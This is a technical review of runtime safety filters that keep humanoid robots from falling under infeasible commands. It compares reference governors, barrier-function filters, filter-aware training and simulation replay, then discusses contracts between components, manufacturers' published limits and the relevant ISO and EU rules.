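Checking each command might prevent a fall. A *safety filter* is a runtime check that changes or rejects a command, or the tracker's output, to keep the robot within a stated limit. The limit might apply to a joint's range, the distance between a hand and a table, or the position of the centre of mass over the feet. Most filters for humanoids enforce limits on collisions and joint angles, but a robot can fall without breaking either kind of limit.

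A filter can reject a dangerous command or reshape it into a safer one. A slower option is to replay the command in simulation before the robot attempts it.

### Reference governors

Control engineers worked on this problem for decades before learned trackers appeared. Their standard tool is the *reference governor*, which Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016) survey in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*. It sits in front of a controller that already works well and changes a command only when following it would break a limit. The command can come from a human operator or a higher-level planner (Garone and Kolmanovsky, 2021, *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance*). *Reference Governor Strategies for Vehicle Rollover Avoidance* (2016) applies the idea to keeping a vehicle from tipping over, a problem somewhat like a humanoid's.

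The simplest governor computes

v_t = v_{t−1} + κ (r_t − v_{t−1})

where r_t is the requested command, v_t is the command that the controller receives, and κ is between 0 and 1. The governor predicts what would happen if v_t stayed constant from now on, and picks the largest κ for which the system never breaks a limit. If κ is 1, the request passes unchanged. If κ is 0, the controller receives the previous command again.

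Suppose a robot is walking forward at 1 m/s and the operator asks for 1 m/s backward. If the largest safe κ is 0.25, the tracker receives a command of 0.5 m/s forward. The next calculation starts from that command, so the robot reverses about as quickly as the predictions allow. A fixed smoothing filter would also slow harmless commands.

An ideal governor would be very hard for an adversary to beat. The governor approves a command only if the robot could follow it indefinitely, so it can always safely keep the previous command, whatever the adversary requests next. This argument covers every possible sequence of commands, which testing cannot do.

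The governor's assumptions are hard to meet. The controller must be stable under a constant command, and the governor needs an accurate model and the robot's current state. The standard calculation is for linear systems, and a humanoid balanced by a neural network is far from linear. Garone and colleagues describe governors for nonlinear systems that predict by simulation, but these also depend on an accurate model.

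Repeating the previous command is also less safe for some types of command than for others. With a velocity command, the robot keeps walking at the last approved speed, which is usually safe unless it is about to hit a wall. With a reference motion, repeating the last pose could freeze the robot mid-stride, so the governor would need to let it finish the step first.

*Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that when the prediction model changes, the previous command may stop being safe, and the safe commands may not lie on the line between it and the new command. For example, a humanoid that has just picked up a heavy box might need to lean back, even though neither the old command nor the new one includes any lean.

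### SafeFlow: safer motions and three checks

*SafeFlow* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns text prompts into motions for the Unitree G1. The system generates motions that should be easier to execute, then rejects those that still look dangerous.

#### Generating motions with a physics penalty

Like a diffusion model, the generator turns random numbers into a code for a short motion in several steps. At each step, SafeFlow decodes the motion and calculates a penalty C for joints beyond their limits, body parts that collide, jerky movement, and fast or abrupt movement of the centre of mass. It then steers the next step away from the penalty:

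ṽ = v − s ∇C

where v is the generator's normal direction, s is the strength of the correction, and ∇C is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. This takes 172 milliseconds per motion segment. Cho and colleagues therefore trained the network to produce similar results in a single step, which takes 11 milliseconds.

They tested the generator on 2,362 ordinary prompts with three trackers. A trial succeeded if the robot completed the motion with its base above 0.3 m. The baseline was TextOp, an earlier text-to-motion system.

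| Generator | TextOp's own tracker | SONIC | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextOp | 80.6% | 81.3% | 74.6% |
| SafeFlow without the physics penalty | 92.8% | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| SafeFlow with the penalty | 97.9% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| SafeFlow with the penalty, in one step | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.7% |

The trackers stayed the same, so the improvement came from the references. Replacing TextOp's generator, without the physics penalty, produced about 60–70% of the improvement.

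SafeFlow's motions were also less varied than TextOp's. This may not matter much, because the two were almost equally varied on prompts for which neither exceeded a joint limit. But SafeFlow gave the robot a different motion for the same prompt, so the robot's success does not show that it could have followed TextOp's motion.

The penalty has a gap that matters for balance. Its term for the centre of mass is

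C_stab = Σ_t ( ‖ċ_t‖² + β ‖c̈_t‖² )

where ċ is the velocity of the centre of mass, c̈ its acceleration, and β a weight. The position of the feet does not appear. A motion that leans slowly past the toes and stays there would incur almost no penalty from this term.

#### Checking the text

The first of SafeFlow's three checks measures how unusual the prompt is. A language model called CLIP converts the prompt to a list of numbers e, and the check calculates

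d² = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

where μ is the average of the training prompts and Σ describes how they vary. A large d means that the prompt is unlike the training prompts, even allowing for the directions in which those vary most.

Cho and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the training prompts, and it accepted 96.3% of the ordinary test prompts. It also accepted 9 of 100 prompts with unfamiliar verbs, such as "levitate", and 23 of 100 that asked for extreme movements, such as a "flying tornado kick". A stricter threshold accepted about 5 of the unfamiliar prompts and about 7 of the extreme ones, but rejected 9.4% of the ordinary prompts.

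The check responds to unusual wording, which is only loosely related to danger. "Crochet a sweater" is an odd request but would probably not make a robot fall. An adversary could look for a dangerous sequence of familiar requests, such as a turn followed immediately by a kick.

#### Checking the generator and the joints

The second check looks for signs that the generator is unreliable. It nudges the motion code in 16 random directions and measures how strongly the generator responds to each. If the responses vary a lot, the check rejects the motion. This is similar to *OneSteer*'s disagreement score.

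This score predicted falls with an AUC of 0.617 in one comparison and up to 0.899 with large trackers. As in the *OneSteer* comparison, AUC is the chance of ranking a fall above a success, so random guessing would give 0.5. The score is a weak warning at 0.617 but would be useful at 0.899. This spread is unsurprising because the score describes the generator, and the tracker also affects whether the robot falls.

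It does catch some problems that the text check misses. The highest-scoring motions from ordinary prompts had an average tracking error of 87 mm, compared with 57 mm for the lowest-scoring motions from extreme prompts.

The third check rejects motions that exceed the limits on joint angle, speed or acceleration. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee balance. Exceeding the limits also does not always make the robot fall. In one of their tests, a physical G1 stayed up in all five trials of TextOp's squat, although 18% of the commanded joint angles were outside the robot's limits.

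#### Attacking the checks

If any check fails, SafeFlow replaces the prompt with "stand" and moves the reference toward a standing pose. In one simulated example, the robot collapsed without the second check and stayed upright with it. On a physical G1, the system rejected "double backflip", and the robot stood until the next prompt.

An adversary could search for motions that score just below the second check's threshold. It could also exploit the short planning window, because the system checks each new piece of motion, about 0.16 seconds long, separately, while a fall can build up over several steps.

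An adversary could also exploit the response to a rejected prompt by asking for a double backflip while the robot is hopping on one leg. The check would correctly reject the prompt, but the robot would then receive a command to stand in the middle of a hop, which could make it fall. Cho and colleagues do not report how often this fallback succeeds from different states, or how many of the 23 accepted extreme prompts ended in falls.

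### ConstrainedMimic: keeping a margin from each limit

The safety check by Morton and colleagues, called ConstrainedMimic, reshapes motions instead of rejecting them. It can act in three places:

- while the software retargets a person's movement to the robot
- on a reference motion that is already in the robot's proportions
- on the tracker's output, just before it reaches the motors

The method describes each limit with a *barrier function* h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a hand near a table, h is the distance between them. The filter requires

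ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that is zero at the limit. In plain words, the robot may approach a limit, but only at a speed that shrinks as it gets closer. If α(h) is 5h, a hand 10 cm above the table can move down at up to 0.5 m/s, and a hand 2 cm above it at up to 0.1 m/s.

The filter then searches for the smallest change that satisfies this condition for every limit at once. When it corrects the tracker's output, it prioritizes preserving the forces at the feet because they keep the robot balanced.

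#### The antigravity lean

For balance, h is the distance from the point below the centre of mass to each edge of the area around the feet. Morton and colleagues applied this barrier to the antigravity lean, a physically infeasible dance move.

A basic version of the filter kept the centre of mass over the original foot positions only by letting the feet leave the ground. When the researchers held the feet in place without accounting for this in the filter, the centre of mass crossed the limit. The full version includes the foot contacts in its calculation and avoids both problems. The example covers only the reference motion, and the paper gives no fall rate for robots following it.

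Like the leaning limit calculated earlier, this barrier suits standing better than walking. Even for a standing robot, α can be set too high. By the earlier pendulum formula, a robot with its centre of mass at a height of 0.7 m can stop without stepping only if its speed toward the toes, in metres per second, is at most 3.7 times the remaining distance in metres. With α(h) set to 5h, the filter would allow speeds at which the robot has to step.

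#### When a safe reference leads to an unsafe movement

A tracker does not reproduce its reference exactly, so making the reference safe may not be enough. In one simulated test, an operator crossed both arms in front of the body. The filter produced a reference without a collision, but the robot's arms collided when TWIST2, a tracker designed for teleoperation, followed it. In another test, the robot made a fast "karate chop" toward a table. The filtered reference stopped above the table, but the robot's hand overshot the stopping point.

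Morton and colleagues ran 100 trials of each combination, varying the speed of the motion and settings such as the table's height. Each result below is the average share of frames in which the robot broke the limit.

| Where the filter acted | Crossed arms, TWIST2 | Crossed arms, SONIC | Chop, TWIST2 | Chop, SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.6% | 37.7% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| On the reference | 8.5% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
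| On the tracker's output | 0.35% | 1.24% | 0.28% | 3.10% |
| On both | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

Filtering the output worked much better than filtering the reference, and filtering both worked best. On a physical G1, filtering only the output allowed small violations during fast movements, probably because the model of the robot was imperfect.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, deal with overshoot by adding a margin to the barrier condition:

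ḣ ≥ −αh + (1/ε) ‖∇h‖²

A smaller ε gives a larger margin. The tests used TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid with a model-based controller instead of a learned tracker. In simulation, the robot was 20% heavier than its controller assumed, and its hands were commanded to follow circles that passed through its torso. An ordinary barrier filter prevented only about half of the collisions. The largest margin tested prevented all of them until α exceeded 30, when jittery commands caused some collisions again.

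A collision filter does little to keep a robot balanced. When Lee and colleagues' robot, TOCABI, stood on one leg, a separate layer calculated the torques needed to keep suitable forces under its foot. When they removed those torques and left only the simple joint controllers, the robot fell.

#### Why the guarantee lapses

In theory, a barrier filter gives the same kind of protection as an ideal governor. If the condition always holds, the robot never crosses the limit, whatever commands it receives. Morton and colleagues list several reasons this fails in practice. Two limits can conflict, in which case their filter relaxes one or both. The motors have limited strength, the filter updates at intervals instead of continuously, and the model never matches the robot exactly.

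An adversary could exploit each of these weaknesses. For example, it could command a fast reach between two obstacles so that avoiding one means hitting the other. It could also attack during a step, since the researchers tested the output filter only with both feet known to be on the ground.

The filter can itself steer the robot toward a fall, because it considers only the next instant. In one example, a robot walking toward a bar at head height could pass under it by bending forward or leaning back, but leaning back made the robot unstable. In another, an obstacle approached a standing robot. The robot needed to take a step, but the filter assumed that its feet would stay in place and found no solution. Morton and colleagues suggest leaving such choices to a human operator or a planner.

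### How a filter can unsettle the tracker

A tracker learns to balance while its outputs go to the motors unchanged. If a filter then changes those outputs, the robot may enter states that did not occur in training. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*.

In one simulated run, the filter moved the robot's torso away from an obstacle. The robot then bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do without the filter. While it was still recovering, its hand met a second obstacle and the filter intervened again. Each correction was the smallest available at that instant, but the filter did not account for how the tracker would respond.

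A second problem occurs when the reference passes through an obstacle. The filter stops the hand, so the tracking error grows and the tracker pushes harder. The filter and tracker can then work against each other until the robot shakes. The tracker also has no information about the obstacle, so it cannot steer the hand around it before the filter intervenes.

#### Training the tracker with the filter

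Mohnot and colleagues' method, CoFiT, continues training the tracker with ConstrainedMimic's output filter switched on. It makes three changes:

1. The tracker receives a description of the nearest limit, including its distance, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which actions would move the robot away.
2. The tracker receives a short history of these descriptions and of the filter's corrections.
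3. The reward penalises outputs that need large corrections or force the filter to relax a limit.

They tested the method in simulated scenes with obstacles placed around household movements. The filter was active in every test. "Filter-only" means that the tracker had extra training with the filter but none of the three changes.

| Tracker and training | Time in violation | Average position error |
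|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, without the filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm |
| TWIST2, filter-only | 19.3% | 3.8 cm |
| TWIST2, CoFiT | 1.7% | 4.3 cm |
| SONIC, without the filter | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| SONIC, filter-only | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| SONIC, CoFiT | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

Compared with filter-only training, CoFiT cut violation time by 91% on TWIST2 and 21% on SONIC. With SONIC, the robot still spent more than a tenth of the time too close to an obstacle, and its position error was nearly twice as high as with training without the filter. Most of that increase was already present with filter-only training. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC does poorly because it receives no information about its position in the room, but they did not test this.

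A physical G1 reached toward a basketball along a path that entered a protected zone around the ball. A safety filter was active in all 20 trials with the TWIST2 tracker. When the tracker had been trained without the filter, operators had to use the emergency stop in five of ten trials because the robot thrashed violently. After CoFiT training, they stopped none of the ten. The SONIC tracker completed all its trials with either kind of training, so the danger depends on the tracker as well as the filter.

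*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) supports the same conclusion for velocity commands. In its test, a simulated Digit was commanded to speed up from standing to 1.2 m/s. The measure of safety violations was 1.0 with no protection, 0.23 with a filter alone, 0.13 with safety training alone, and zero with both. These figures come from a single speed change, so they are weak evidence about harder commands.

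An adversary could look for references that keep the tracker and filter in conflict, perhaps by moving a hand target in and out of an obstacle at the frequency that shakes the body most. CoFiT should make this harder, but its training scenes contain near misses and mild obstructions, and the reference never reacts to the robot the way an adversary's would.

### Pulling commands back toward familiar ones

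Another kind of filter learns which commands suit the robot's current situation. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, trained a G1 tracker that also predicts the next command from the robot's recent movements. The prediction consists of four clusters of likely commands. When a command arrives, the filter finds the cluster that fits it best. If the command is more than a set distance from the centre μ of that cluster, the filter moves it closer:

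z* = μ + (R/M)(z − μ)

where z is the command in coded form, M is its distance from the centre, adjusted for the cluster's spread, and R is the largest distance allowed. The direction from the centre stays the same, so the robot attempts a milder version of the request.

This lets the filter treat the same command differently in different places. Sitting down makes sense when there is a chair, but the robot would fall if it did so in open space. The tracker has no camera, so it has to infer from contact whether a chair is there.

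The researchers tested trackers on 136 motions that were implausible for the robot, such as ones with missing supports or body parts passing through each other. Their own tracker succeeded on 83.1%, compared with 70.6% for Humanoid-GPT, 67.6% for HoloMotion-1 and 50.0% for SONIC. The trackers also differed in their training, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

A likely command can still be unsafe, and an adversary could search among the commands that the filter leaves unchanged. Results from *CMP* (2026), an earlier method for legged robots that handle objects, suggest that an adversary would find unsafe ones. CMP estimates which commands its controller can survive and moves the others to the edge of the survivable region. It improved survival by up to ten times in unfamiliar situations and failed in 3 of 45 hardware trials. In two of those failures, the corrected command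 was still unsafe. In the third, the method overestimated safety and the robot began to oscillate.

### Replaying the command in simulation

None of the runtime checks on humanoid trackers described so far tries out the whole command first. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *HuG*, do so while preparing training data for a G1 that picks up objects. Their software designs a grasp and plans a path to it without collisions. A simulated robot then attempts the whole movement with the same controller that the real robot will use. The attempt passes if it meets three conditions:

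- The robot lifts the object at least 5 cm and holds it.
- The robot does not fall or tilt too far.
- The hand stays close enough to its planned path.

In one run, 298,000 planned movements reached this stage and about 81,000 passed. The simulation rejected the other 73%, even though they had already passed checks on joint angles and collisions, which shows that purely geometric checks can miss many failures. The 73% is not a fall rate, because dropped objects and inaccurate hand movements also count as failures.

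The replay step also improved the finished system. The physical robot grasped 94.6% of the objects it located, compared with 69.4% when the researchers trained the system without replay. The difference was larger at table heights below those used in training, where the full system succeeded in 71–81% of simulated trials and the version without replay in 3–6%.

RoboForge and *OmniTrack*, described earlier, also use simulation before deployment, but to repair references instead of rejecting them.

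Replay tests balance directly with the actual tracker, so it avoids many of the gaps in the other checks, but it takes a lot of computing time. HuG's data took about 700 GPU hours for 600,000 movements, or roughly four seconds each. Peng and colleagues note that developers must repeat the process when the controller changes. The real robot does not replay each new grasp before attempting it.

A runtime version would have to simulate the next second or two of movement in a fraction of that time, starting from an accurate estimate of the robot's state. An adversary would look for commands that pass in simulation but make the robot fall on the real floor, or that cause a fall just after the replay ends. A command that topples the robot 30% of the time also has about a 17% chance of passing five replays in a row, so an adversary that tries many such commands will get some through.

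| Approach | Main advantage | How an adversary might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the command, as Cho and colleagues do | Simple and fast | Stay below the threshold, or trigger a rejection at a bad moment |
| Reshape it, as Morton and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues do | Keeps part of what the operator wanted | Find a command that is still unsafe after the change, or whose correction upsets the tracker |
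| Replay it first, as Peng and colleagues do offline | Tests balance with the real controller | Exploit differences between the simulation and the real robot |

Rejection makes most sense for commands that can wait, such as a request to dance. Teleoperation commands need reshaping, because an operator cannot work with a robot that keeps stopping. Replay suits recorded motions, where a delay does not matter.

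### What the robot does instead

When a filter rejects a command, the robot must do something else, so the filter is only as safe as its fallback. Cutting the power would make a humanoid collapse. Standing still is often the best choice, but Cheng and colleagues point out that an emergency stop or a return to standing can be dangerous during a fast movement on uneven ground.

The monitor built by Sun and colleagues addresses this by estimating whether the robot could stop safely from its present state. It can trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state from which stopping would fail, but it also raises false alarms. At its most cautious setting in simulation, it correctly classified 99.4% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. At a middle setting, it correctly classified about 94% of each. On five new runs of a physical G1, it correctly classified 94% of unsafe states and 70% of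 safe ones.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies the industrial safety standard SIL 2. That seems premature because, in a separate test, raising the floor friction cut detection from 89% to 75%, and an operator may not know the friction in advance.

A stricter design would approve a command only if the robot could still stop safely after following it for the next moment. As with the reference governor, the robot would then always have a safe fallback, but it would be a tested stop instead of the previous command. Mohnot and colleagues mention *predictive safety filters*, which check each action against a backup plan in this way. The main difficulty for a humanoid is knowing when the stop will work.

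### Testing filters with a search

None of these humanoid studies seems to have tested its filter against an adversary that searches for commands that cause falls. Cho and colleagues used 200 unusual prompts written in advance by a language model. Morton and colleagues varied their test motions at random, and Cheng and colleagues used a fixed set of clips. Sun and colleagues came closest to a search with their targeted sampling, but they took the starting states from runs of one ordinary task and did not choose commands to make the robot fall.

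A suitable experiment would treat the filter and the tracker as one system. The adversary would send commands to the filter, observe the robot's response and be rewarded for falls, including those that follow a rejected command. Researchers would train one adversary with the filter on and another with it off. Replaying commands from the adversary trained without the filter would be too easy a test, because that adversary was not trained to exploit the filter's weaknesses.

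The results should also include how many ordinary commands pass unchanged and how closely the robot follows them, because a filter that replaced every command with "stand" would score very well on falls alone.

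## Who should guarantee that a command is feasible

The tracker, the command source and the filter between them may come from three different companies, and a fourth may assemble them and deploy the robot. If the robot falls because it could not follow a command, it is not obvious which company should make a change.

### Four answers

#### The tracker must survive any command

No paper or manual seems to defend this view in full, so the case for it is a reconstruction. Only the tracker's output moves the robot directly, and the tracker can in principle ignore any command and keep the robot balanced. As long as the robot is in a state from which it can avoid falling, no command makes a fall unavoidable. A tracker could therefore perhaps prevent a fall under any command, even though none could follow every command. Every command also passes through the tracker, including those from AI models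 built after the robot was sold.

A tracker can have trouble knowing which commands to ignore. *OmniTrack* points out that a real robot does not measure its global position or velocity, so its tracker often cannot judge whether a reference is feasible and tries to follow it anyway. A tracker that ignores commands too readily is also dangerous, because the robot might not move when an operator tells it to step out of the way of a forklift.

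#### The command source must issue only feasible commands

Li and colleagues conclude that the tracker should receive only feasible commands. Their system ensures this even during live teleoperation by sending the operator's movements to a simulated robot first. The real robot then copies the motion that the simulated robot produced.

A planner also has more time than a tracker, because it works a second or more ahead. It may have cameras, and it can choose a different route.

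Some manuals already give the sender numerical duties. For the arms of the A2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company AgiBot, AgiBot's *Motion Control Section* tells developers to keep every joint below 3 rad/s and 6.28 rad/s². It recommends sending 100 commands a second and smoothing them with at least a basic filter:

y_k = (1 − a) y_{k−1} + a x_k

where x is the requested angle, y is the angle sent and a is a number between 0 and 1. This filter is a poor way to keep the acceleration limit. If the request jumps by 1 radian while the arm is at rest, the limit requires a to be below about 0.0006, and the arm then needs 16 seconds to cover even 63% of the distance. A planned movement that speeds up for half the distance and slows down for the other half takes 0.8 seconds within the same limits. A developer could therefore take the manual's advice on smoothing and still break its limit on acceleration.

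The main objection to making the command source guarantee feasibility is that it may have very little information about the tracker. In *HumanoidVLN*, a navigation model rarely led to falls on one humanoid but led to falls in most episodes on another. A person with a joystick also can't calculate which commands the tracker can follow without a fall.

#### A separate layer must check each command

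Some limits are unknown when the tracker is trained, such as where a customer's table will stand. Morton and colleagues therefore want a layer that accepts new limits after training and works with any tracker. They also found that trackers break limits known in advance, such as not letting the arms collide. Their filter can run more than 1,000 times a second, so speed is not an obstacle.

Another argument for a filter, which the cited papers do not make, is that engineers can inspect and test a small filter more thoroughly than a large neural network. But existing filters are better at checking for collisions than at checking balance, and their corrections can destabilize the tracker.

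#### The integrator must answer for the combination

An *integrator* is a company that combines a robot with other hardware and software for a particular job. The best evidence for making the integrator responsible for feasibility comes from Mohnot and colleagues. When they combined a tracker with a filter it had not trained with, their physical robot thrashed violently in half of its trials. A supplier that tested only its own part would have missed this problem.

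Mohnot and colleagues divide the work between components. They expect the tracker to handle an obstacle that slightly obstructs a movement, and the planner to find another way if an obstacle blocks the path completely. They do not discuss which company should be responsible.

An integrator can only manage this if it knows the tracker's limits. If the supplier does not publish them, the integrator has to find them by testing, which may involve letting the robot fall. Making one company responsible also does not settle which component should prevent the fall, so this answer has to be combined with at least one of the others.

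### Contracts between components

Engineers can divide the work with an *assume-guarantee contract*, an idea from software and systems design. The developer of a component guarantees how it will behave, provided that certain assumptions hold. For a tracker, the contract could be

if x₀ ∈ S, c ∈ A and w ∈ W, then x_t ∉ F for all t ≤ T, and x_T ∈ S

As before, x is the state, c is the commands and F is the set of fallen states, while w is the outside conditions, such as the floor. The contract allows starting states in S, commands in A and conditions in W. If the starting state, commands and conditions are all allowed, the robot will not fall.

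Requiring x_T to be in S extends the guarantee from each period to the next. Without this requirement, the robot could finish one command upright but in a state from which the next permitted command makes it fall.

In return, the developer of the command source promises to issue only commands in A. If the robot falls, engineers can tell from its logs which promise failed. A command outside A indicates a fault in the command source. If every assumption held, the tracker's developer has to fix the tracker.

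Nobody can currently prove such a guarantee for a humanoid with a learned tracker. A developer could instead promise a maximum probability of falling. To support a limit of one fall in 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 random runs without a fall. Even then, a command source might repeatedly issue a dangerous sequence that those runs missed.

An adversarial search can use A to limit which commands it tries. Any fall it finds while the other assumptions hold violates an absolute guarantee, whether or not the command was reasonable. If the command turns out to be physically infeasible, the developer wrote A too broadly.

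### A contract for walking

The contract below is for an imaginary humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the ground. The numbers are illustrative and would need testing on a real robot.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Speed | At most 0.8 m/s forward or backward, 0.3 m/s sideways and 0.8 rad/s of turning, with a further limit on combinations |
| Acceleration | At most 1 m/s² forward or backward, 0.5 m/s² sideways and 2 rad/s² of turning |
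| Posture | The robot starts upright, with its torso within 10° of vertical and its hands empty |
| Floor | Level to within 2°, with a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1 |
| Delay | A new command arrives at least every 0.1 seconds |
| Fallback | After 0.2 seconds without a command, the robot slows down at 1 m/s² and then stands still |

The first five rows are assumptions, and the last is part of the guarantee.

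The floor needs a minimum friction coefficient because the robot may slip. By the pendulum formula used earlier, stopping in one step from 0.8 m/s requires a coefficient of about 0.31, so a minimum of 0.5 leaves some margin. The floor also needs a maximum because Sun and colleagues found more unsafe stops on floors with higher friction.

The fallback also requires the command source to leave the robot room to stop. If the radio link fails while the robot is walking at 0.8 m/s, the robot travels 16 cm before it begins to slow down and another 32 cm before it stops. The planner therefore has to keep about half a metre of clear floor ahead, in addition to the space the robot's body needs.

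Delay can make commands exceed the acceleration limit even if the sender obeys it. If a planner raises the commanded speed smoothly at 1 m/s² and no command arrives for 0.1 seconds, the next command is 0.1 m/s higher than the last one received. For a tracker that runs 50 times a second, that increase happens in a single step, which is an acceleration of 5 m/s². The contract should therefore apply the limit to commands as they reach the tracker, and the receiving software should smooth out such jumps.

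### Dangerous combinations and sequences

Separate limits on forward, sideways and turning speed allow all three to reach their maximum together. The contract could rule this out with

(v_x/0.8)² + (v_y/0.3)² + (ω/0.8)² ≤ 1

where v_x is forward speed, v_y sideways speed and ω turning speed. The robot can still reach any one of the maximum speeds if the other two are zero. The formula allows only 52% of the combinations that the separate limits would, and it removes the most extreme ones. The right shape for a real tracker might be quite different, and a search would have to find it.

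Seven commands in *SuperMimic* made the robot fall by combining walking with very fast turns. Separate limits on walking and turning speed would have let all seven through if the limits were wide enough to allow each speed on its own.

The A2's *Motion Control Section* gives a combined limit of this kind. The robot can squat by up to 25 cm and bend forward by up to 30 degrees, but the permitted bend depends on the depth of the squat. The maximum bend is zero with the legs straight, rises steadily to 30 degrees at 8 cm, stays there until 17 cm and then drops to 25 degrees at the deepest squat. This combined limit forbids about 19% of the combinations that the two separate ranges would allow.

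Software that clips each commanded velocity separately can also change the robot's path. Suppose a planner commands 1.6 m/s forward and 0.8 rad/s of turning, which gives a curve with a radius of 2 m. If the software cuts only the forward speed to 0.8 m/s, the radius shrinks to 1 m, and the robot may hit a wall that the planned path avoided. Scaling both velocities down by the same factor would keep the path.

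Limits on individual commands also fail to rule out dangerous sequences, such as commands that switch at the intermediate frequencies that toppled Cassie. An acceleration limit of 1 m/s² would still let a command swing from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s and back every 1.2 seconds. A contract could also set a minimum time between reversals, but the developer would have to search a range of frequencies to choose that minimum.

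### What manufacturers publish

Manufacturers' manuals contain parts of such a contract. Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* describes a function for the G1 that clips velocity commands to an allowed range, but does not give the range. It also lists no special reply for a clipped command, so a planner may receive no indication that the robot is moving more slowly than commanded.

AgiBot's *Locomotion Control*, for the smaller X2, gives a range for each speed mode. The forward limit is 0.8 m/s in the default mode and 1.8 m/s in the fastest ordinary mode. *Velocity Control*, from the humanoid maker Fourier, gives no numerical limits. Fourier's robot silently ignores velocity commands unless the developer has first selected the right command source.

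| Robot | Published velocity limits | When commands stop |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | Top speeds of 1 to 3 m/s for running mode only | Stops after 1 second by default |
| AgiBot X2 | Separate ranges for each speed mode | Sets the velocity to zero after 0.2 seconds and returns to standing mode after 2 seconds |
| AgiBot A2 | Separate ranges, which depend on the control mode | Stops stepping after 0.5 seconds in navigation mode |
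| Fourier | None | Slows to a stop when the command expires, after 1 second by default |

None of these pages gives a maximum acceleration for walking commands or a limit on combinations of the three speeds. AgiBot tells X2 developers to keep velocity commands "smooth and continuous", but without a number, developers cannot test their software against that instruction.

The X2 also makes it difficult to command a smooth start to sideways walking. From a standstill, it starts stepping sideways only when the command reaches roughly 0.5 to 0.7 m/s. If a developer raises the command gradually from zero, the robot stands still until it sets off with a target of at least half a metre per second. AgiBot warns that these thresholds, which the network learned, may change with the firmware, so a contract should name the software version it covers.

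Switching between command sources could cause another jump. On the X2, an operator's remote control overrides most developers' programs. If a program keeps sending 0.8 m/s while the operator uses the remote control to keep the robot still, the tracker's command may jump from zero to 0.8 m/s as soon as the remote control times out, even though both sources sent steady commands.

An interface can also return an error instead of clipping the command. ZSIBOT's *ZSL-1 SDK API Definition*, for a robot dog that can stand on two legs, lists an error for a speed command that is too large. An error alerts the developer to the problem, but the robot then needs something else to do.

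#### Starting states and fallbacks

Unitree restricts some commands according to the robot's state. While the G1 is moving, it will not switch to most other modes, because the change could unbalance it. The robot enforces this starting-state condition itself, so the developer does not have to remember it.

The exception is damping mode, which is always available as a last resort. Unitree lists it as having no balance control, so it can't be the fallback in a contract that guarantees no falls. UBTECH's *Precautions* includes a similar warning about a research humanoid whose remote stop button freezes every joint, after which someone has to hold the robot up if it is standing.

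#### Duties left to the operator

Manuals usually describe the floor in words. AgiBot's *User Manual X2* requires a flat environment and warns against steep slopes, while the *G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a German distributor, specifies flat and hard ground. An operator can't tell from either description whether a polished warehouse floor is acceptable.

A contract has to cover the load on the robot's own computers as well as the commands. AgiBot's *Boundaries & Disclaimer for Secondary Development* forbids X2 developers to start many programs in quick succession while the robot is standing or walking, and recommends starting at most two per second. Starting too many can congest the network, which can slow the motion control and make the robot fall.

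### Standards and EU law

The most relevant standard, ISO 25785-1, is unfinished. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing it for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

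The draft's published scope covers all significant hazards during intended use and specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse. It does not mention infeasible commands. Sending a command that topples the robot could count as intended use or as misuse, but the scope does not specify whether the tracker, the command source or a filter should deal with it. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means, so the final standard may not specify this either.

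The standard excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. This matters because the most direct evidence of a real humanoid falling from velocity commands involved a person moving a joystick. The standard could cover the same robot if an AI model controlled it. A second part of the standard, on integration, is still to come.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, already divides the work between makers and integrators. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its applications. ISO published new versions of both in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. The scope of ISO (2025) treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" and sets requirements for safe design, risk reduction and the information supplied with it. But ISO's proposal for the new standard says ISO 10218 does not address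 the risks of mobility, so it offers little help with a walking robot's balance.

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is a law rather than a voluntary standard, and most of its duties are due to apply from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to design control systems so that logic errors and foreseeable human mistakes do not lead to hazardous situations. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, which could affect an integrator that connects a new AI model to a humanoid.

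The regulation has no specific rule on infeasible commands. Its general duties probably cover some of them, since a manufacturer can easily foresee that someone will move a joystick back and forth quickly. It is harder to say whether a manufacturer should foresee a rare sequence that only an adversarial search would find.

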